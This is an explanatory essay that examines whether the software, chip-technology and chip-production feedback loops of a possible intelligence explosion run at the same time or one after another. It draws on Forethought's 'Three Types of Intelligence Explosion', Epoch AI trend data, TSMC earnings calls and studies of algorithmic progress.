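# Do the feedback loops of an intelligence explosion overlap? Software, chip technology and chip production running together

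## What are the three feedback loops, and what does it mean to say they stack?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so effectively that progress becomes very fast. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would end up far behind.

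*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) adds a point that Good left unstated, which is that the design step repeats. A first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at building AI. This repetition makes the process a feedback loop.

There is no agreed speed at which progress becomes an explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at years of advances arriving in months or less. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) set no threshold because they consider any exact figure fairly arbitrary. Their paper, from the Oxford research institute Forethought, splits Good's single loop into three, so it is the source of the claim that the loops overlap.

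### Once round each loop

Good's phrase "the design of machines" covers work as different as writing training code, designing chips, and building chip factories. Davidson and colleagues give each kind of work its own feedback loop.

In the software loop, AI does the research and engineering that staff at frontier AI companies do now. It improves everything except the hardware: training algorithms, training data and "post-training enhancements", which are techniques such as fine-tuning that developers apply after a model's main training run. These gains feed back into the research in two ways. Better methods yield a more capable model from the same chips, and a more efficient model lets the same chips run more copies. Ord writes the second way as an equation, L = C × A, where L is the amount of AI research labour, C the computing power that runs it and A the efficiency of the software. If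 A doubles while C stays the same, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers, who then start on the next improvement. Ord adds that a model built on this equation alone describes a "labour explosion", since the researchers multiply without becoming more capable. He treats it as something of a lower bound on what could happen.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the thinking done at semiconductor companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The result is better chips from the same number of factories. AI companies then train and run their models on these chips. Even with the software unchanged, more computing power lets them train more capable models and run more copies, so more and better AI labour goes back into semiconductor research.

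The chip production loop increases the number of chips. AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the chip factories (fabs). More fabs make more chips, developers use the chips to train more and better AI, and that AI designs better robots to build more fabs.

The paper calls the choice of three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary. One could split the software loop into training new models and enhancing existing ones. One could also separate chip design from the development of ASML's machines, since new designs can often go into production without delay, while new machines must first be built and installed. Some advances belong to two loops, as when a better manufacturing process improves each chip and also lets the same fab make more of them. Chan and colleagues use only two categories, hardware and software. How much the loops overlap therefore depends in part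 on how one defines them.

### A common unit, and three kinds of explosion

The usual measure for comparing a better algorithm with a new fab is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company finds a training method that reaches the same result with half the calculations, its effective compute doubles without any new chips. Because the quantities get very large, writers in this field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

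Davidson and colleagues estimate that effective compute has recently grown by about one order of magnitude a year. Each year, computing power has grown by a factor of 4.2 and algorithms have become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies to 12.6. They also estimate that three orders of magnitude have produced roughly one jump in capability as large as the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3.

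They then sort intelligence explosions by the loops each one needs. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology intelligence explosion needs the software and chip technology loops, but no automation of physical labour. A full-stack intelligence explosion needs all three loops. If the software loop is strong enough to produce an explosion alone, the result counts as a software intelligence explosion even if AI is also designing chips.

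### What "stacking" claims

Three feedback loops can combine in seven ways, and the paper accepts that an explosion could in principle involve any of these combinations, in any order. It narrows them to three using two premises. The first is that AI will take over software work first and chip production last. The second is that the loops will probably "stack cumulatively", with "earlier feedback loops still operating when later feedback loops begin".

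The second premise is an assumption, which the paper supports with a few sentences, mostly in footnotes, rather than a model or data. The paper gives two reasons for it. AI will probably automate software research before hardware research, and hardware research before manufacturing, so the earlier loops should already be running when a later one starts. If an earlier loop has slowed by then, progress in the later one will give it new room to advance. The paper does not present smooth overlap as certain. In the "bumpy" scenario, one of three it describes as fairly plausible, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, and chip-driven explosions follow later, starting somewhat slowly.

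The second reason is also a partial concession, because a loop that has levelled off and needs new chips to restart it is not "still operating" in any strong sense. "Stacking" covers at least three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The first claim is that gains from the three loops multiply. Suppose that within a year software becomes 3 times as efficient, each chip becomes 1.4 times as powerful, and the number of chips doubles. Effective compute then rises by 3 × 1.4 × 2 = 8.4 times. Adding the gains (200%, 40% and 100%) would give only 4.4 times. On a logarithmic scale the gains do add, to about 0.92 orders of magnitude (0.48 + 0.15 + 0.30), with roughly half coming from software. Davidson and colleagues can therefore find the total room for growth in a full-stack explosion by adding up the orders of magnitude available to each loop.

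The illustration's figures are invented but close to recent growth rates. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year for five years, and the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts growth in hardware performance at 43% a year. The two hardware factors multiply to 2.8. This is a little above the growth rate found by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which is 2.5 times a year since 2024 for the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The comparison is loose because Epoch's figure covers only new sales. The illustration also simplifies by treating every chip in use as 1.4 times better,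 when only new chips improve.

Gains from the loops multiply because of how effective compute is defined, whether or not the loops run at the same time. In an example from 80,000 Hours, AI compresses three years of software progress into one, and 10 million AI workers become 270 million. The stock of chips doubles the following year, bringing the total to 540 million. The total would be the same if both gains had come in the same month, so this multiplication is not evidence that an earlier loop keeps going.

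The second claim, joint strength, is that loops too weak to sustain acceleration on their own might sustain it together. Suppose that each doubling of research effort makes software only 1.6 times better. The workforce of AI researchers then less than doubles, and the loop slows down. Suppose also that each doubling of effort in chip research makes chips only 1.4 times better. If AI does both kinds of research, the combined gain is 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24, so a doubling of effort more than doubles the workforce and progress can accelerate. (These numbers too are invented.) *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for an economy with many research sectors, in which technological feedback and the reinvestment of output must together overcome diminishing returns. Unlike multiplication, joint strength requires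 the loops to overlap in time, because both must be adding to the same workforce during the same period. If software has stopped improving before AI starts to improve chips, the 1.6 in the example becomes 1.

The third claim is that, in that case, a later loop can restart an earlier one by giving it new room to improve. New chip designs allow software written specially for them, and more computing power can make further software improvements possible. More and better fabs could do the same for chip technology. If this is right, a pause between loops need not mean the earlier one is over. How much the restarted loop adds depends on how much room a new generation of chips opens, which is an empirical question.

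### Overlapping progress and overlapping loops

None of the recent growth rates above depends on AI doing the work. Software, chips and chip supply have already improved at the same time, mainly because people worked on all three. For the feedback loops to overlap too, gains in each area would have to enlarge the AI workforce that produces the next gains.

In the illustration, the first year's 8.4-fold rise is the same whether human engineers or AI produce it, but the following year differs. If human engineers produce it, the next year begins with about as many engineers as before, working with better tools. Better tools are already a weak kind of feedback; Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips that power better chip-design software. If AI does the research in all three areas, the next year begins with a research workforce up to 8.4 times as large, or a smaller but more capable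 one if developers use part of the gain for larger models.

People and AI share the work for a long stretch between these extremes, so one has to decide when a loop "begins". In a footnote, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill compare how much faster progress would go with 1% more human researchers and with 1% more AI researchers. The transition to AI-driven progress starts when the effect of the extra AIs exceeds a tenth of the effect of the extra people, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. They call these cut-offs arbitrary and think the transition could take anything from months to decades.

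They propose the measure for AI research as a whole, but one could apply it to each loop separately. The choice of cut-off then matters a good deal for stacking. If the chip technology loop begins when AI makes a modest contribution to chip research, it may well begin while software is still improving fast. If it begins only when AI does nearly all of that research, the software loop has had much longer to slow down.

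In 80,000 Hours' account of the hardware loop, AI companies sell the work their chips do, spend the revenue on more chips and so earn more revenue. This can happen while people still build every fab. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use a stricter definition of the chip production loop, in which AI and robots do the building, so this would not yet count. People using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether a booming chip industry meant that a second loop had started.

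### Why needing more loops means a less sudden explosion

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* makes two claims that look inconsistent. The first is that adding the chip technology loop can only make AI progress faster and more sudden. The second is that an AI-technology explosion, which includes that loop, would probably be less sudden than a software explosion, and a full-stack explosion the least sudden of all.

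The first statement compares one world with and without an extra loop. Better chips contribute another factor greater than one to effective compute, so the world that has them moves faster. (This takes for granted that the work on chips does not starve software research of AI labour and computing power. A developer who cared only about speed would avoid that, but nothing guarantees it.)

The second statement compares two possible worlds. In the first, the software loop is strong enough to cause an explosion by itself, and the main delay in each round is training a new model, which currently takes about three months. In the second, the software loop is too weak, so an explosion also needs better chips, which take many months to print in quantity, or new fabs, which take years to build. The chip loop speeds up the explosion in the second world, but it is still slower than the explosion in the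 first. Similarly, patients who need two drugs may recover more slowly than patients who need one, even though the second drug helps everyone who takes it.

The ranking applies when no faster explosion has come first. In the paper's "rapid" scenario, a software explosion of six orders of magnitude or more comes first and improves technology enough to shorten the delays in chip research and fab construction. The chip-driven explosions then start very quickly, before software progress has noticeably slowed.

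## Why is software expected to start first and chip manufacture last?

Davidson and colleagues expect the software feedback loop to start first, chip technology next and chip production last. They base this partly on how easily AI can take over each kind of work, and partly on time lags, the delays between making an improvement and having better or more AI as a result. The argument from lags has better evidence, because chipmakers tell investors how long a fab takes to build, while the date when AI will take over chip research is still a forecast.

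### What makes some work easier to automate

Software research takes place entirely on computers, and AI companies have what they need to automate it. They can generate the training data themselves and have AI agents work in the same code and on the same experiments as their staff. Software improvements also bring benefits soonest, so a company that wants fast progress will automate software research first. Some companies already use AI agents heavily for this work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the coding-agent usage of OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers, has recently doubled roughly every month. Usage may grow much faster than what the AI contributes to the research.

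Chip research is virtual too, since the chip technology loop covers only cognitive work, but Davidson and colleagues still expect AI to take it over later than software research. Much of the knowledge is held by individual specialists who pass it from master to apprentice and don't work for AI companies, so AI developers have little to train on. The tasks are also more varied than in software, and it is harder to check automatically whether AI has done them well, because hardware experiments happen in the physical world. For example, an AI that proposes a new way to etch a silicon wafer has to wait for someone to test it.

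Chip production adds physical work along the whole supply chain. AI would need advanced robots for this, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

### How long each loop takes to go round

For software, the main lag is training a new frontier model, which Davidson and colleagues put at about three months in early 2025. It has probably grown since. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Extrapolating that trend gives about five months by late 2026.

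The trend toward longer training runs should not continue for long, because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date. If it starts training T years before then, its computing time is proportional to T. But if hardware and software together improve at a continuous rate g, starting that early multiplies the run's effective computing power by e^(−gT). The product T × e^(−gT) is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power per dollar. So g is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years. This matches Epoch's central estimate of 8.6 months, which training runs would reach around May 2027 on the current trend. By the same formula, runs would get shorter in a software explosion.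 If algorithms improved 30-fold a year, the best length would be just over three months.

A full round of software research includes more than the training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step in a long process, after companies have run experiments at various scales, generated synthetic data and trained models they never release. Some of this work can happen while the previous model is still training, so the time it takes can't simply be added to the three or five months. Other software gains need no new training run. Developers could implement and test some post-training enhancements in a day, and Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected enhancements are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute.

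Chip technology faces two lags, one before the factory starts printing a new design and one while it prints enough chips to matter. Davidson and colleagues say that printing can begin within weeks. This is plausible for a design that uses an existing manufacturing process, but designs for a new process wait much longer. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said in July that customers were already submitting finished designs for A14, the company's next major process, with volume production to follow in 2028. That is a wait of at least about a year and a half. Designers also have to commit early. In remarks reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, TSMC said it engages with customers two to three years or more in advance.

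Davidson and colleagues estimate that producing as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months, based on NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which had been doubling about once a year. More direct data support a similar estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which implies a doubling in seven or eight months. That figure includes growth in both the number of chips and their quality. Dividing it by 1.43, to remove the 43% annual growth in hardware performance that Stanford HAI reports, implies that the number of chips roughly doubled in the year. Chip numbers and computing power can grow at very different rates over short periods. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips rose by about 65% while their total computing power doubled, which Epoch AI attributes to a shift towards more powerful models.

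The 12-month figure depends on how fast chip production is growing. If the stock of chips triples in a year, the factories have added twice the original stock. At that rate, without further growth, they would need 18 months to make as many chips as now exist. The lag in the chip technology loop therefore depends partly on how fast people, or later robots, expand chip production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that delivered chips take additional time to install, but a developer could equip its largest training runs in under a year by giving them a bigger share of the new chips.

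The paper gives the lag for chip production only as "years". Wei was more precise in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026): a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. TSMC's second fab in Arizona, for example, was built by April 2026 but will begin volume production only in the second half of 2027. A project can look faster if the company announces it after preparations have begun, or if the schedule is measured to the start of production rather than to full output. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports plans, in October 2026, for a fab that would start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. TSMC can also add some 3-nanometre capacity without a new building by converting older production tools, but this reduces its capacity for the older process.

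These figures support the paper's ranking of the lags. If training runs have lengthened as the trend implies, the software lag was probably somewhat closer to the chip lag in 2026 than in early 2025. Both are still much shorter than the lag for fabs.

### Fast and slow parts of the same loop

A single lag for each loop hides large differences within it. Davidson and colleagues accept this in an appendix, where they divide each loop further:

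| Loop | Faster parts | Slower parts |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fine-tuning and other post-training work | Training a new model; collecting data from physical experiments; adapting algorithms to new hardware |
| Chip technology | Designing a chip for existing factories | Developing new lithography machines, which print the circuits; basic materials science |
| Chip production | Putting the final parts of a fab together | Making the machines that make the machines that make lithography machines |

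The slow parts of one loop can take longer than the fast parts of the next. For example, a team that assembles a fab from finished parts may be done before a materials scientist's discovery reaches any chip. The order is therefore clearest for the typical work in each loop.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why a loop need not move at the pace of its slowest part. One is that AI will automate the fast parts first, and the resulting progress should help shorten the slow ones. The other is that the slow parts often contribute little. They say basic materials science, for example, contributes little to chip progress compared with chip design and the research at ASML.

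ASML's research is an awkward example, because its new machines are slow to reach the fabs. An early reader of the paper objected that improvements in chip technology must take longer than the months assumed for that loop, since they often require new fabs, and the authors agreed. TSMC's Wei said in July 2026 that developing a process such as A14, building the capacity for it and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. Much chip research therefore takes at least as long to have an effect as building a fab, because its results are put to use in new fabs.

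How much this matters depends on the share of chip progress that comes from new processes, which seems to be well under half, judging by TSMC's figures. Compared with the previous major process, TSMC's A14 process will be 10 to 15% faster at the same power and fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area. Together, these gains make a chip of a given size at best about 1.4 times as powerful. The two processes enter volume production two to three years apart, and growth of 43% a year would make chips two to three times as powerful in that time. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the improvement comes from chip design and other sources that do not have to wait for a new process. A lag of many months is about right for those sources.

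### Ways the order could fail

The case for this order is weakest in placing chip design well after software. The reasons for expecting AI to automate chip research late apply mainly to manufacturing research at companies like TSMC and ASML. Chip designers do much of their work in software and simulate a design before anyone manufactures it. Some of them also work at companies that build AI. Google, for example, trains frontier models and is one of the largest designers of AI chips on Epoch AI's list, so it has access to the data and workflows for both. AI could plausibly take over chip design almost as early as software research, with manufacturing research following some years later.

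Automation is also gradual, so none of the loops has an obvious starting date. As a made-up example, if the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes ten years in software, and chip research follows three years behind, the two shifts overlap for seven years. The arguments about data and tacit knowledge support the claim that software will be ahead at any given moment, but not that its automation will be finished, or even far ahead, when AI starts to matter in chip research.

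Suppose AI took over software research and chip research on the same day. Davidson and colleagues argue that a software explosion, if one were possible, would still come first, because the chip technology loop would take longer to feed back on itself. A company can install better software on every chip it already owns, while a better chip design improves only the chips that factories make afterwards.

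An invented example shows the size of the effect. Each round of software research takes three months and doubles efficiency, and on the first day AI designs a chip twice as powerful as the current one. After a year, four rounds of research have made software 16 times as efficient. Factories have produced as many new chips as there were old ones, so total computing power has tripled. It would have doubled with the old design, so the chip research has contributed a factor of only 1.5. If each software round takes five months, only two fit into the year, but software still contributes a factor of 4.

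This result assumes that each round of software research multiplies efficiency by as much as the last. If the rounds instead multiply it by 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, efficiency rises about 4.2-fold over the year, and software progress is already slowing when the new chips arrive in quantity. In that case software still gets a head start from its short lags, but its feedback loop is not strong enough to cause an explosion.

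Money can expand chip production long before robots do. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned capital spending for the year from a range of $52 billion to $56 billion to a range of $60 billion to $64 billion, and announced a further $100 billion for Arizona. People will build these fabs, so this is not yet the chip production loop on the strict definition, but the supply of chips is already growing quickly. "Last" therefore refers to when AI and robots take over the building, and the number of chips can start to rise before then.

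Money does less to shorten the lags. TSMC's expansion plans fall short of demand, though its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks to them because the company prepares capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance. Wei said on the same call that packaging, the step that joins finished chips into a working unit, was in such short supply that it limited his customers' growth. Thubron, in *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time" ...*, also reports shortages among equipment suppliers and in power, and delays to TSMC's American plans from environmental permits and a lack of workers. Suppliers have lags too. An analyst on the July call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. Wei's repeated claim that there are "no shortcuts" is about what today's companies can do with human labour, so it is weak evidence about how fast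 a fab could be built with abundant AI and robots, and better evidence about the years before then.

The division into three loops has also met objections. One reader of the paper suggested that a full-stack explosion might look less like the automation of chip factories and more like AI labour enlarging the whole economy, since at some point more chips need more energy, but still expected the focused automation of chip production to cause most of the acceleration. One of the paper's authors agreed with the substance and said they had explained it badly. A related objection was that the paper measured the room left for better chips in calculations per unit of energy, though chip technology can improve without changing this ratio. The author conceded the point but stood by the estimate for chip technology and chip production combined. The total is therefore unchanged, but the line between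 the two loops is less certain.

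## Does an earlier loop keep running after a later one begins?

The assumption that the loops add to each other could be true in two ways. Software may still have room to improve when AI starts improving chips, or it may have levelled off and need better chips to start improving again. Davidson and colleagues use both arguments. They estimate how much each technology can still improve, but not how much further improvement one loop makes possible in another.

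### How much room each technology has left

The numbers come from a companion essay, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which is presented as a rough research note. The essay estimates headroom, or how much further a technology can improve before physics effectively stops it, and leaves out human obstacles such as regulation.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much software can improve by comparing an AI with a human learner. Over a lifetime of learning, a brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They suppose that the first AI to match top humans will need 10^29 FLOP of training. This figure comes from assuming that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be proportionally as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If one operation in the model is as useful as one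 in the brain, the model learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, so software can improve by at least that factor.

It could probably go further, because the brain is a poor guide to the physical limit. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of what they learn from is low quality. Evolution also found the brain's learning methods by blind search, within biological constraints. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that these factors add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15. Forethought takes the midpoint, 12. (A PDF version of the three-loops paper has 13 in its summary and 12 in the body.) These estimates cover only training efficiency, so other kinds of software progress would add to them.

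For chips, the limit comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The best possible chip would then do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, against about 10^13 today, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude. The current kind of chip seems able to improve only about 200-fold, or about two orders of magnitude. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go beyond the limit.

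Energy also limits chip production. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases could give AI 300,000 times as much energy, a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

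The software figure is the least certain, mainly because of the gains it includes beyond the level of the human brain. In comments on *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's authors said he had interviewed people about possible improvements and how large they might be, and had others review the answers. He called the allowance for all other possible improvements "especially ungrounded" and accepted that the real uncertainty was much wider than in the paper's simulations, which already used a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude for the gains left after AI has fully automated AI research.

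The first five orders of magnitude are also less certain than the subtraction implies. If developers could reach top human level with 10^27 FLOP, software would have to improve by three orders of magnitude, not five, to match a human learner. The chip estimate depends on how many bits a real circuit erases per operation. If it erases 1,000 instead of 10, the room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 4.5.

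### A loop can run and still add little

If algorithms kept becoming 3 times as efficient each year, they would take about 25 years to use up twelve orders of magnitude of improvement. Software progress is more likely to slow down long before it reaches a physical limit, because improvements get harder to find.

Davidson measures this difficulty with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

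At the physical limit r must be zero, because more research can't improve software any further. Suppose r falls in a straight line from 1.2 to 0 as software efficiency rises through the 12 orders of magnitude below that limit. It drops below 1 after only two of them, which ends the explosive phase, though the loop keeps running more and more slowly. Halfway to the limit, r is 0.6 and each doubling of efficiency takes more than one and a half times as long as the one before. After nine orders of magnitude, each doubling takes at least five times as long as the last. If r started at 3.6 instead, progress would keep accelerating for almost nine of the twelve orders of magnitude.

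This makes "still operating" an easy condition to meet. Suppose AI-designed chips and new fabs double the world's computing power every year, while AI improves software by 10% a year. The software loop is running, but it supplies only about 12% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The loops can reinforce each other much only if the earlier one supplies a good part of the growth in AI labour while the later one is under way.

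Software progress may also slow in stages, because software consists of parts with separate limits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. A kernel that runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Parts that AI can't improve may also hold back the rest. If a training run has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one almost free, the run still costs about half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which stalls unless AI starts to improve the other step.

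They also cite a test by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Human researchers' returns diminished much more slowly. The agents used up the easy gains quickly on this task, but a single optimisation task can't show when software progress as a whole will level off.

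### Can new chips give software more room?

More chips can help a slowed software loop by running more AI researchers and more experiments, as long as software can still be improved. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses these experiments as a possible bottleneck. Under the stronger reopening argument, additional computing power also makes new software improvements possible.

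Suppose software can improve by three orders of magnitude on today's chips before it levels off, and better chips later add two orders of magnitude of computing power. If the limit on software doesn't depend on computing power, effective compute rises by five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. If each order of magnitude of computing power also allows another half an order of magnitude of software improvement, software gains one more order of magnitude, and effective compute rises by a factor of one million.

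This reasoning does not fit easily with the headroom estimates. Forethought adds 12 orders of magnitude for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production to get 23 for a full-stack explosion on Earth, as if software had the same limit however many chips there are. New chips can't push software past a physical limit, so they can only help developers reach more of the 12 orders of magnitude than their current chips allow.

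The next table extends the example to Forethought's limits, assuming that 3 of the 12 orders of magnitude are within reach today. Better chips and more chips could together add 11 orders of magnitude of computing power on Earth.

| Software reopened per order of magnitude of computing power | Total when chips add 2 | Software within reach when chips add 11 | Total when chips add 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
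| None | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Half an order of magnitude | 6 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| One order of magnitude | 7 | 12 (the physical limit) | 23 |

Only the last row reaches Forethought's total. If software levels off early and new chips allow little further software progress, the full sequence ends many orders of magnitude lower than the sum of the three limits suggests. Effective compute, the usual unit of measurement, obscures this question. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that this unit reduces algorithmic progress to a single number and can't represent gains that depend on scale.

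### What past algorithms reveal about scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways a new algorithm may change the line that relates capability to the logarithm of training compute. It may raise the whole line, which gives the same gain at every compute budget, or make the line steeper, which gives larger gains at larger budgets. Software gains depend on chips only in the second case.

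Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which kind had mattered more. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed known improvements from small models and measured how much more computing each model needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9. Published estimates for other improvements, such as better training data, raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

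They then trained two types of network at a range of sizes: the LSTM, which language researchers used before 2017, and the Transformer, which has since replaced it. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the scale of training in 2023, they estimated that switching to an early Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data cut it by another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and improvements that work equally well at any scale cut it by a factor of 2.6.

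Their product is roughly 3,360, much closer to the original estimate. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. (*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary of an earlier version by the same authors, gives 91% for training budgets in 2025.) At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years.

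The 88% depends on a long extrapolation, from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters to compute budgets of about 10^22 FLOP. The study notes that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gains if the difference in slopes is 25% larger or smaller. It includes no experiments on training data and stops in 2023, before reasoning models became widespread. The omission of data may matter a good deal, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data.

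More computing power widens the Transformer's efficiency lead over LSTMs, but counting that as reopened software progress would exaggerate what the next generation of chips adds. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers, each trained with more computing power than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a plain Transformer, over which they have a constant twofold advantage. A developer who already uses Transformers gains nothing extra from the widening lead over LSTMs, so more chips bring only the improvement that the Transformer's own scaling trend predicts.

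Real reopening requires new algorithms that developers can use, or recognise as useful, only with more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues think such algorithms may exist, including some that do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* offers some historical support. It reports that a team at the University of Chicago's XLab concluded, from a literature review and some small tests, that researchers had needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the biggest past advances. This is better evidence for reopening than the 88%, but it doesn't show how much each new generation of chips would reopen.

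### Did algorithms need more chips, or did researchers expect them?

Cunningham and colleagues contrast two simple models of how capability depends on algorithms and computing power. In the usual one, capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms always help, so new chips don't make any additional software improvements useful, as in the first row of the table. Their extreme alternative, which corresponds to the last row, is C = min(A, T) × T. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² and better algorithms add nothing until developers have more computing power. If the algorithms are already good enough, ten times as much computing power raises capability 100-fold. Half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithmic improvements that previously added nothing.

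In the second model, the software loop could in principle keep producing algorithms that don't help until new chips arrive. In practice, AI might not find these algorithms, because nobody could test them until then.

The same paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing and searched for such algorithms. If the stock of chips were fixed, people or AI might instead look for ways to make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. It is hard to tell from the 2012 to 2023 record whether this explanation is right, because training budgets grew throughout.

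Stacking depends on which explanation is right. If the best algorithms really need more chips, software progress will probably level off early on a fixed stock of chips, then resume when new ones arrive. If researchers merely chose algorithms that suited their growing budgets, software can improve much further without new chips and is more likely to be still improving when the chip technology loop starts, although new chips will then help it less.

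Several readers have taken Gundlach and colleagues' results as evidence against a software explosion. One commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* wrote that without growth in hardware and spending, software improvements would be more of an "intelligence damp squib". In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulates AI research with fixed computing power and a fixed number of human researchers, and finds a software explosion in 49% of cases. The main uncertainty is how fast AI gets more efficient at tasks it can already do. When the simulations are ranked by this rate, an explosion occurs in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. If growing budgets produced much of the measured progress, the lower estimates are a better guide to what would happen on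 a fixed stock of chips.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious. It argues that scale-dependence can support a case for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model. Scale-dependence could help a software explosion because AI companies already have very large budgets, so a discovery that makes the line steeper would bring them a larger gain today than it would have in 2015, even if they bought no more chips.

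The reopening argument needs less guesswork for chip technology. If energy efficiency rose 43% a year, the recent rate for hardware performance, it would reach Forethought's 200-fold limit for the current kind of chip in about 15 years. If AI made progress ten times as fast, efficiency would reach the limit in about a year and a half, less than the three to five years TSMC needs to build a fab and bring it to full output. Chip research could then run out of improvements that existing fabs can make, and new fabs with new machines would let it continue.

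### Overlap or succession

The main argument against overlap is that software may level off years before AI's work on chips adds much computing power. Suppose AI takes over software research and improves efficiency a thousandfold in a year, and then progress stalls, much as in the "bumpy" scenario. Two years after the stall, AI takes over chip research. Its first designs use existing factories and need about another year to make up a large part of the world's computing power. Improvements that require a new manufacturing process take five to seven years at TSMC's current pace. Even the faster designs don't add much computing power until about three years after software stalled, so the loops run one after the other.

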